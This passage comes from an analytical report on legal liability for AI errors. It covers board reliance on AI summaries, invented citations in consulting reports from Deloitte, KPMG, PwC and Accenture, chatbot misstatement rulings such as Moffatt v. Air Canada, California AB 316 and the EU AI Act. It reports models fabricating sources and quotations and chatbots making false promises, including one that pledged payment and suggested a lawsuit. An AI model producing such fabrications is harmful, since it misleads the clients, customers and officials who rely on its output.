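The legal status of an AI summary can therefore depend on who produced it. If the company secretary makes the summary, checks it and circulates it, the directors have received information from an officer. If a director privately uploads the board papers to ChatGPT, no officer or adviser has supplied the summary, and neither provision clearly protects the director. Goodwin (2026), an American law firm, adds that the company may lose control of confidential papers entered into a consumer tool. The wording of the statutes, as well as good practice, thus supports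 Lee's preference for agreed policies over private use.

A director outside these provisions loses a helpful presumption but is not automatically liable, and can still argue that the reliance was reasonable in the circumstances. A director who used a summary to find the important passages and then read them in full would have a good argument.

Bell asks how a director can meet the Australian condition of an independent assessment when nobody may know what data the model drew on or how it reached its conclusion. Directors cannot observe an accountant's thinking either, and no court expects them to, but an accountant can explain the method, must meet professional standards and may be liable for a careless answer. A model can also give an explanation on request, but that explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. An independent assessment therefore has to use evidence from outside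 the model, such as the target company's accounts or a valuer's opinion.

Australian directors also cannot delegate a decision to a model. Section 198D lets them delegate powers to an employee or "any other person", and Bell concludes that an AI system is not a person under the Act. If directors delegate to a manager who uses AI, they remain responsible for what the manager does unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the manager was reliable and competent. It is unclear whether a manager who lets a model do the whole task is still the delegate or has, in substance, passed the power to the model.

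None of these protections would have helped Drebber and O'Connor. The business judgment rule and section 189 apply when someone accuses a director of breaching a duty, such as the duty of care. Oppression concerns whether a shareholder was treated unfairly, so even bad advice from an experienced lawyer would not have made it fair to exclude Landes.

### Warnings that a board ignores

Directors must also supervise the company between decisions. In Delaware this is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach it. Directors can utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or they can have one and consciously ignore what it reports. Both require bad faith, which is hard to prove, but a director who acts in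 bad faith also loses the exemption from damages.

Shareholders sometimes meet this standard. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people, and the court allowed the shareholders' claim to go ahead. Management had followed some food safety rules, but this was not enough, because safety was central to the business and the board had made no effort to set up its own system for monitoring it.

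A similar lawsuit could arise over AI. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft letters rejecting claims, and its auditors tell the board that one letter in ten cites an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy. If the directors knowingly leave the system running, they are ignoring a warning that the company is breaking the law. Relying on a false figure in an acquisition paper would more likely count as misjudging business risk. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable under Caremark for that kind of mistake. The duty is therefore more likely to apply to AI whose use breaks the law or endangers people than to AI that gives poor strategic advice.

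It is unclear whether any court has yet applied Caremark to a company's use of AI. Krafton was a contract case and did not test it. According to Fortune (2026), Will noted in her ruling that executives must exercise independent human judgment, but that is not a finding about board oversight. Bell, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, finds it "not difficult to imagine a wave of litigation" over companies' and directors' use of AI.

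Australian law deals with ignored warnings through the ordinary duty of care, so a claimant does not have to prove bad faith. In his penalty judgment, Lee (2026) said the Star case was about senior officers who failed to respond properly to information about legal, regulatory and reputational risks. In the main ruling, he held that directors may rely on management without verification until they know, or should know, of facts that would make a prudent director suspicious. They must then make enquiries.

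For a board that receives AI-assisted papers, an invented source could be such a fact. A director who did not know that the finance team used a model might reasonably have trusted the team's first report. Once someone finds that two of the report's references do not exist, the director should ask how the team checked the rest of it, and how it checked the next report.

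## Consulting reports with invented sources: Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

Many organisations buy analysis from consultancies, so a model's errors can reach them in a well-known firm's report. Since August 2025, outsiders have found invented sources or false claims in reports from Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. In November 2026, the consultancy Accenture faced a similar accusation.

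Deloitte wrote its reports as paid advice for governments and admitted that AI played a part in the errors. KPMG and PwC published theirs to attract clients, and AI is alleged to have caused the errors in them.

| Publication | Purpose | Reported errors | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte on an Australian welfare system (July 2025) | Paid advice, A$440,000 | More than 50 suspect citations, an invented quotation from a judge | Admitted |
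| Deloitte on health staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador (May 2025) | Paid advice, just under C$1.6 million | At least four invented papers | Admitted for some citations |
| KPMG on AI agents in customer service (October 2025) | Marketing | 40 of 45 citations altered or untraceable, false claims about named organisations | Alleged |
| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024–2026) | Marketing | Invented citations, unsupported claims about customers | Alleged |
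| Accenture research paper (accusation in November 2026) | Published research | Up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies | Alleged |

### An Australian report, from draft to decision

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review it and establish whether the software's rules could be traced back to law and policy. The review cost $440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. This mattered because the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled people's income support under the framework, as Austaxpolicy reports.

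Letters and e-mails released under freedom of information law show how the errors got into the report. Deloitte had asked to use AI, and the department agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's computer code. But in a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte disclosed that just before delivery its team had also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

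The finished report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams. It also quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, and the order contains neither those paragraphs nor the quotation.

Deloitte's staff could have caught these errors without any legal expertise. According to the letter, they had given the model a complete list of sources. If so, any book in the finished references that was not on the list had to be a mistake. If the model added the quotation while shortening the summary, comparing the short version with the long one would have exposed it. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate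 review and oversight processes were not followed".

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also had a chance to catch the errors. E-mails it released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and references, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The official had evidently checked the links, but this did not expose the invented books because their references had no links.

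Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the false sources after publication and approached the *Australian Financial Review*, which questioned the department on 22 August. Officials then checked the references line by line. They found more than 50 suspect citations, according to GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references. Some entries marked for review had only small faults, such as a misspelt name or a wrong report number, but officials could not find several of the sources.

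By then the report was already in use. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations states on the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) that it has begun to deal with the urgent problems Deloitte identified. The department published a corrected version of the report on 3 October 2025 and corrected it again in February 2026.

### Who had a reason to check

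Checking every reference would have been cheap compared with the A$97,587 that Deloitte later had to refund. The draft had at least 138 footnotes. Assuming ten minutes per footnote and a rate of A$250 an hour, checking 138 footnotes would have taken 23 hours and cost A$5,750. If the check would have found every false source, it was worth the cost as long as the chance of having to pay such a refund was above about 6%.

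But a consultancy pays a refund only if someone notices the errors. If outsiders notice them in one flawed report out of five, the check saves the firm money only when the chance that the report is flawed exceeds 29%. This calculation leaves out the firm's reputation, which was probably worth far more to Deloitte than the refund, but damage to reputation also depends on discovery. A client suffers from bad advice whether or not anyone traces it to a false source, so the client has a stronger reason to check than the consultancy does. However, the department had paid Deloitte partly for quality assurance and expected it to have done the checking.

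A client that has published a report also has a reason not to scrutinise it. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, wrote to Deloitte that the errors put both organisations' reputations at risk. She nevertheless pressed the firm for corrections and money. In Canada, officials worked more closely with Deloitte when its errors came to light.

### A health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which is short of nurses and doctors, commissioned a staffing plan from Deloitte. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the plan ran to 526 pages and that the province paid for it in eight instalments. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, revealed that the plan cited at least four papers that did not exist.

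According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte used the invented papers to support claims about virtual care, recruitment, financial incentives for staff and the effects of the pandemic. One citation listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada replied that AI did not write the report but had helped with "a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations.

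Government e-mails later showed that officials had cleared a draft reply to The Independent with Deloitte, which asked for a small edit. The health minister disliked the agreed statement and wrote her own. The department maintains that it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). Even by that account, officials consulted Deloitte while preparing a reply to questions about its work.

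### Marketing papers from KPMG, PwC and Accenture

KPMG's *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* described how companies around the world serve customers with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and opened an investigation. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

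GPTZero found the errors, and such discoveries promote its product. Fortune (2026) reports that the company says its citation checker is more than 99% accurate, while critics often fault tools that detect AI-written text for flagging human writing. GPTZero's findings about citations deserve more trust than its findings about authorship, because anyone can check whether a cited source exists. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* notes that the *Financial Times* verified the errors in the KPMG report, and the organisations' denials are also independent evidence.

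GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* classed only five of KPMG's 45 citations as accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but altered its title or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero counts an altered title as a possible hallucination, which is a stricter standard than many readers would use. It suspects that KPMG used an AI referencing tool, because the same odd mistakes, such as a topic in place of an author, recur throughout the list. This is plausible, but the mistakes do not prove how KPMG wrote the report.

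The investigators also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Their judgments show that the accuracy of a citation is a poor guide to whether the source supports the claim.

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Looking up the titles would have cast doubt on 11 well-supported claims and passed four that lacked full support. Someone had to read the sources to find the false claims. One source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, mentions "agents", but they are human employees. Another is a railway company's press release from 2019, years before AI agents were on the market.

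In July 2026, GPTZero reported similar faults in four PwC Middle East papers. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* lists the papers, whose subjects include government services and cybersecurity for electric vehicles. One paper promoted a PwC product, Citizen Pulse, by claiming that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia relied on it. The Decoder reports that no evidence supports this claim. PwC answered that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", which does not address the claim about customers. GPTZero also rated this paper 84% likely to be entirely AI-generated, but critics distrust this kind of detector.

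The most recent accusation is against Accenture. In *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, Cawley (2026) says that a research paper from the firm contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. The fictitious case studies are the more serious charge, since executives may copy an example without checking the footnote.

No client paid for the PwC papers, but International Accounting Bulletin points out that PwC meant them to help its partners win consulting work. Such papers can therefore influence strategic decisions, as when a bank's directors approve an expensive AI project because they have read that a rival already runs one. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems repeat a respected firm's false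 claims. A manager who checks a model's answer against a consultancy's report may mistake the report for an independent source when another model wrote the passage.

### Do the recommendations still stand?

Deloitte defended both of its reports by arguing that the wrong citations did not affect its recommendations. This can be true, since much of the Australian work compared software with written rules and did not depend on a law professor's book. Newfoundland's health department similarly argues that it values the plan mainly for its staffing forecast model, which the false citations did not affect.

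According to DigiconAsia, Rudge replied that misquoting the law undermines a review meant to assess whether a department complies with it. His objection is strongest for the invented quotation, which stated that officials must have evidence of a debt before they cut someone's benefits. That may well be good law, but a department cannot use the quotation to defend its system in court because the judge never wrote it.

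Some of the replacement sources that Deloitte proposed suggest that it looked for support for certain claims after making them. One replacement does support the firm, because Deloitte exchanged a false title attributed to the welfare scholar Terry Carney for a real article by Carney from the same issue of the same journal. The author had probably used the real article, and the model had garbled its title. But Deloitte replaced an invented article on social security attributed to Adams with her article on the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. For one of the invented books attributed to Burton Crawford, officials thought the report meant her 2017 book on the constitution, while Deloitte proposed a 2020 collection on executive power. If the authors had read a source before making the claim, Deloitte should not have had to guess which source it meant.

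In Deloitte's Newfoundland report, the false citations matter more for some claims than for others. One invented paper supported the statement that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which few people would dispute. Other false citations supported conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If a province pays nurses retention bonuses because of an invented study that says bonuses work, it has no evidence for that spending unless Deloitte can supply other evidence.

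A firm could settle the matter by removing every false source and showing what evidence remains for each recommendation. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the Australian report, but in its letter announcing the results, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, the firm only affirmed that the findings were unchanged. The report also relies partly on interviews and documents that Deloitte cited as "held on file". Readers cannot look these up, so they have to trust that Deloitte was careful, and the errors in the public references gave them reason to doubt it.

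Deloitte's recommendations may all be right, but a client that accepts the defence is taking them on the firm's word, after paying for advice it could trace to evidence. Even a low error rate makes at least one falsehood likely in a long report, as the earlier calculation for 40 claims showed, so one bad footnote is not enough reason to reject all 526 pages. But the firm should then have to show its evidence for the recommendations on which the client will spend the most.

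### Refunds and disclosure

On 8 September 2025, Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. She argued that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte agreed to the refund. Deloitte did not answer The Independent's questions about a refund in the Newfoundland case.

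A refund covers part of the fee but not the losses from following bad advice. To recover larger losses, a client would have to sue, and the consultancy's professional insurance might not pay. People other than the client may have even less recourse. In the *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that accompanied the Australian report, Deloitte accepts no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. A jobseeker who lost benefits because of a mistake in the review would probably find it hard to recover anything from Deloitte.

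Deloitte's disclosure was incomplete even after the errors became public. The firm told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Rishniw objected that nobody had mentioned generative AI to her department. When Deloitte listed its changes to the report later that month, the changes included a note on the AI tool for analysing code, which the department had approved, but no note on the use of AI for citations, which had caused the errors.

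Governments have since changed their contracts. New templates from Australia's Department of Finance let an agency either forbid a consultant to use AI or consent to it. A consultant that wants to use AI must describe how it would do so. If the agency consents, the consultant must use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records.

Newfoundland and Labrador added AI terms to its contract templates ten days after The Independent's first story and added more in January 2026, according to Brake's *Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). Bidders must declare every intended use of AI, and the province may refuse, modify or audit any use. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to identify AI use in advance, paNOW reports. The federal government kept a separate C$1.1 million contract with Deloitte, according to the headline of Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands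 by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

Requiring permission alone would not have prevented the Australian errors, because Deloitte asked permission for one use of AI and its staff then used it for something else. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* that clients can hardly tell whether an individual consultant is using a language model. The duties to check output and keep records are more useful because they give the client something to inspect before it accepts a report, and a clear breach of contract to point to if the records are missing.

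These rules bind suppliers, but clients can introduce errors too. Newfoundland's 10-year education plan also contained false citations, which its two authors believe appeared after the draft went to the government. A client that edits a report with AI needs to check its own changes, or it may blame a consultant for a source its own staff added.

### A complaint to the accountants' watchdog

Professional bodies can punish careless work even when a client does not complain. In November 2025, Chris Bruce, a Newfoundland resident, reported Deloitte to Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador, which licenses accountants in the province and can suspend a licence or refer a case to a disciplinary panel. The body began an investigation but dropped it in May 2026 without considering whether Deloitte had done anything wrong.

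The body had no jurisdiction because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with it. The accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, is registered but had no part in the report, and none of the body's members worked on it. Management consulting does not require an accountant's licence. Bruce told Brake that the consultants were using the good reputation of Deloitte's accountants without accepting the same obligations.

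Bruce's criticism of the branding is fair, because the report carried the name "Deloitte" and identified the company behind it only on the last page. Accountants' rules might not have prevented the errors, since a licensed professional can also fail to check a footnote. But a disciplinary body could at least have asked who checked the citations and published the answer.

The distinction also matters to directors who want legal protection when they rely on an adviser, because a brand's reputation in auditing is weak evidence of competence in consulting. Before signing a contract, directors should ask which company will do the work, who will check the sources and whether any professional body could discipline the people involved.

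## When a firm's chatbot misinforms a customer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Deloitte's staff could read the model's text before the client received it, but customers see a website chatbot's answers as soon as the software produces them. A company must therefore decide whether to let a system that sometimes errs answer customers on its behalf at all. The best-known ruling on the consequences of such errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

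### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not get the reduced fare after they had travelled.

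Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought both tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

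Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The software may have just selected answers that an employee had written in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how courts will treat hallucinations, although its reasoning does not depend on the type of software.

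### Why Air Canada had to pay

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his paraphrase of the airline's argument, though many accounts attribute them to the airline. The argument would have been weak even for a human representative, since employers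 are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another, or to check one against the other. This is also sensible because Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answer with its policy once, while each customer would have had to repeat the comparison. Some customers also have nowhere else to ask. BZ's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025) reports that two Dutch regulators warned in October 2025 that company contact pages increasingly lead only to a chatbot and that customers often get inaccurate answers.

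Rivers gave the least reasoning for his finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. He did not say what tests the airline should have run or ask how often the chatbot was wrong. A company that could show thorough testing might still have a defence. However, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability, under which a company pays for its chatbot's false statements no matter how careful it was.

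Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (His own figures for the tickets and taxes give damages of C$670.88, but he made two C$10 addition errors in the airline's favour.) He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice without the promise of a refund, but did not order the airline to repay the whole price. He valued the flights at the reduced fare, so Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had promised.

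Air Canada might have had a stronger defence in its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but it did not submit the terms it relied on, so Rivers could not consider them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an e-mail discussion among legal scholars, Low (2024) wondered whether the tariff contained a clause excluding everything outside the written contract, and whether such a clause would hold against a consumer. In the same discussion, Steve Hedley called the ruling, which does not bind other courts, "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

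Awards this small also give companies little reason to improve their chatbots. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises 200 customers a year a refund of C$650 each. The customers lose C$130,000, but if only one in twenty pursues the matter, the company pays C$6,500. A check that costs C$50,000 a year and prevents 80% of the errors would save the customers C$104,000 but the company only C$5,200. The company would therefore have no financial reason to adopt the check unless it cared about its reputation.

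### Germany: a clinic's chatbot and Google's summaries

In Germany, consumer associations can sue over misleading business practices without finding a customer who lost money. One of them sued the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled on 12 May 2026. According to HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the answers of Aesthetify's chatbot as the company's conduct.

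Two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify. When someone asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. According to the company, an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's material. That material did not contain the false claim, so the chatbot appears to have hallucinated it.

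Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that visitors know such systems make mistakes. The judges answered that the company had enough control over it. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". It could have done so before launch, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The judges also thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot if it believed otherwise. They did not decide whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

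The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 for the warning letter. The risk of such fines is a much stronger reason to fix a chatbot than occasional refunds are. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

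On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, its generated summaries of search results (LG München I, 2026). A publisher and its subsidiary had complained about the summary that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's search box suggested. The summary connected the publisher with dubious companies, although none of the linked pages did.

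Search engines in Germany usually have to act on other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this protection did not apply because the summary contained new conclusions in new wording, which made it Google's own statement. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. They issued an interim order against most of the statements, but the publisher had not asked for damages.

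A Hamburg court likewise held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that a German association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The claimants in Munich and Hamburg sued over model output about them that was shown to others, not over output they had relied on themselves, so their cases protect reputations and do not follow the reasoning of *Moffatt*.

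DLA Piper knew of no American ruling on a case like *Moffatt* as of June 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July an American court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google is liable.

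### China: a promise that did not bind

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A man had asked a general chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he presented evidence of the error, the chatbot promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the same court. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. He lost, and neither side appealed.

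Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, says the court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability did not apply and the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The chatbot's promise did not bind the developer because an AI system cannot act as the developer's agent or express the developer's intentions. CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* notes that the user also had to show concrete damage. That would be hard for someone who had already found evidence that the campus did not exist.

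These rulings can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy, and Aesthetify's misstated its doctors' qualifications. Both companies knew the right answers and could have tested the obvious questions before launch. The developer of a general chatbot, by contrast, cannot check in advance what the chatbot will say about every university in China. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore unlikely to protect a company that uses a chatbot for customer service.

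The Hangzhou reasoning could still matter if a shop's chatbot offers an absurd discount. A court might hold that the offer did not create a contract, but that the shop must compensate a customer who reasonably relied on it and lost money. A customer who talked the chatbot into selling a car for one euro would probably get nothing under either approach.

Liang advises AI providers in China to warn users clearly and repeatedly. But the German judges gave little weight to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, and the experiments with medical students suggest that a general notice changes behaviour very little. A specific warning, such as "this assistant cannot confirm refunds", would give a company a better argument that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer.

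### What California's AB 316 forbids and allows

California has ruled out the argument that Rivers found remarkable. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. If someone claims that AI harmed them and sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited Air Canada as a company that had tried this defence, and knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence even without the law. The law's main effect may therefore be that claimants no longer have to argue against it.

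The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would keep defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Amendments of September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain, as a later analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316* records. Suppose that a Californian hotel's chatbot wrongly promises a guest free cancellation. The hotel can still argue that:

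- the guest would have booked anyway, so the promise did not cause the loss
- nobody could have foreseen the error
- someone else was partly at fault, such as the vendor that supplied the chatbot

A hotel that is barred from arguing that its chatbot acted on its own could still argue that the answer was unforeseeable, which could bring back some of what the law excludes. The success of this argument depends largely on how precisely a court describes the error. Hardly anyone could predict the exact false sentence, but any company that installs a language model can expect it to be wrong sometimes about common questions. The Hamm judges reasoned this way about the doctors' titles. The defence should be more convincing when a user has deliberately manipulated the chatbot, or when a vendor has changed the model without telling the hotel.

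AB 316 does not create a right to compensation. As the Senate committee stressed, claimants must still prove every element of their case.

### Losses without a statement

This limits what the law can do for people harmed by a bad strategy. Suppose the kitchen-equipment maker believes the invented €900 million market figure and builds a factory in Poland. Sales disappoint, so it closes a plant in Germany. Eighty employees lose their jobs, a parts supplier loses €300,000 in orders, and the company's shares fall. The table applies the test from *Moffatt* to the supplier.

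| Element | Moffatt | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes, as a customer | Doubtful for an internal plan |
| False statement | The chatbot's answer | None reached the supplier |
| Carelessness | Yes | Probably, if nobody checked the figure |
| Reasonable reliance | Bought full-price tickets | None on the false figure |
| Loss | C$650.88 | €300,000 |

The supplier's loss is far larger, but its claim fails because the company told it nothing false. The employees have the same problem. *When AI Gets It Wrong* (Cybersecurity Law & Strategy, 2026) similarly says that a business can be liable for misrepresentation when it communicates false information, while errors in strategic decisions may harm the business without immediately making it liable to outsiders.

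The supplier has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate such losses when carelessness causes them, partly because one mistake can affect an unlimited number of people. If the supplier could sue, its own suppliers and the café opposite the closed plant might be able to sue too. Careless statements are an exception because fewer people usually receive and rely on them. European Union product liability law would not compensate the supplier, since it mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of data.

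The supplier could have a claim if the facts were slightly different. If the company had written to the supplier that orders would double because of the Polish market, and the supplier had bought a machine as a result, it would have relied on a statement by the company. The supplier would still have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and that relying on a sales forecast was reasonable. A forecast can also turn out wrong without anyone having been careless.

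Employees can sometimes use the same rule. Rivers took his five elements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision about a man who moved from Calgary to Ottawa for a job. The interviewer had described the project without mentioning that the company had not yet approved its funding. The man later lost the job, sued and won. An employee who moved to Poland because a manager repeated a model's false figures might have a similar claim, but a colleague who lost a job in Germany without hearing those figures would not.

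Shareholders may have a claim under securities law if the company published the false figure and investors relied on it. If the figure appeared only in the board papers, shareholders depend mainly on the duties that directors owe the company, and they often bear such losses themselves because of the business judgment rule.

The law thus gives a company more reason to check what it tells outsiders than what it tells its own board, even when a mistake in a board paper could do far more damage. It can also make it safer for a company to keep its plans from suppliers, because sharing a mistaken plan risks legal claims. A supplier that depends on one customer should therefore negotiate a minimum order or a long notice period, which would protect it whether a model or a person made the mistake.

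## What European Union law covers and what it leaves out

The parts supplier in the Polish example had no claim because it never heard the false figure. The European Union also has a law specifically on AI, a new law on defective products and strict rules on personal data. A hypothetical case with a larger loss can show whom these laws would help.

Suppose a German bicycle maker with 600 employees and annual sales of €120 million asks a generative model how many cargo bikes people buy in Spain. The model invents a high figure and cites a survey that does not exist, and nobody checks that the survey exists. The company opens a Spanish plant in spring 2027, finds few buyers and gives up in autumn 2028 after losing €20 million. It then dismisses 200 employees in Germany, using a second AI tool to rank them. The company could try to sue its managers, but German company law, which has its own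 business judgment rule, would govern that claim.

### Four classes of AI use

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026, mainly to postpone or lighten duties. The Act regulates AI systems largely by what they are for, not by how often they are wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four classes:

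- prohibited practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour
- high-risk uses, which bring duties for both the provider and the deployer
- uses that require transparency, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are talking to a machine
- all other uses, to which the Act adds few duties

The Spanish forecast falls into the last class, but some transparency rules apply to the model that produced it. Providers must mark generated text in a machine-readable way, and those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The bicycle maker's managers already knew that a machine had written the figure. They needed to know whether it was true, which such a mark does not show.

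### Why choosing a strategy is not a high-risk use

Under *Article 6* of the European Union's AI Act, an AI system can be classified as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III. A market forecast has no safety function, so only Annex III is relevant here.

The European Union's *Annex III* covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It does not mention business strategy, and many of its entries concern decisions about individuals. If a bank uses AI to judge whether a person can repay a loan, the system is high-risk because the entry covers the creditworthiness of "natural persons". That entry does not apply when the bank uses AI to assess the bicycle maker, though bank supervisors have their own rules.

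The entry closest to the example is point 4(b), on employment, which includes systems intended for decisions affecting "the promotion or termination of work-related contractual relationships". It probably does not cover the model behind the forecast, even though the forecast led to the dismissal of 200 employees, because the model was not intended for such decisions. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider has in mind, as stated in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Here the provider sold a general assistant, and the company used it for a forecast about bicycles. If later effects counted, almost any business software could become high-risk, because almost any business failure can lead to job losses.

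A tool that advises companies how many jobs to cut at each plant would be a harder case. It names no employees, but its purpose concerns dismissals. The phrase "decisions affecting" in point 4(b) is broad enough to include it, but the rest of the point is about individuals' behaviour and performance, which suggests a narrower meaning.

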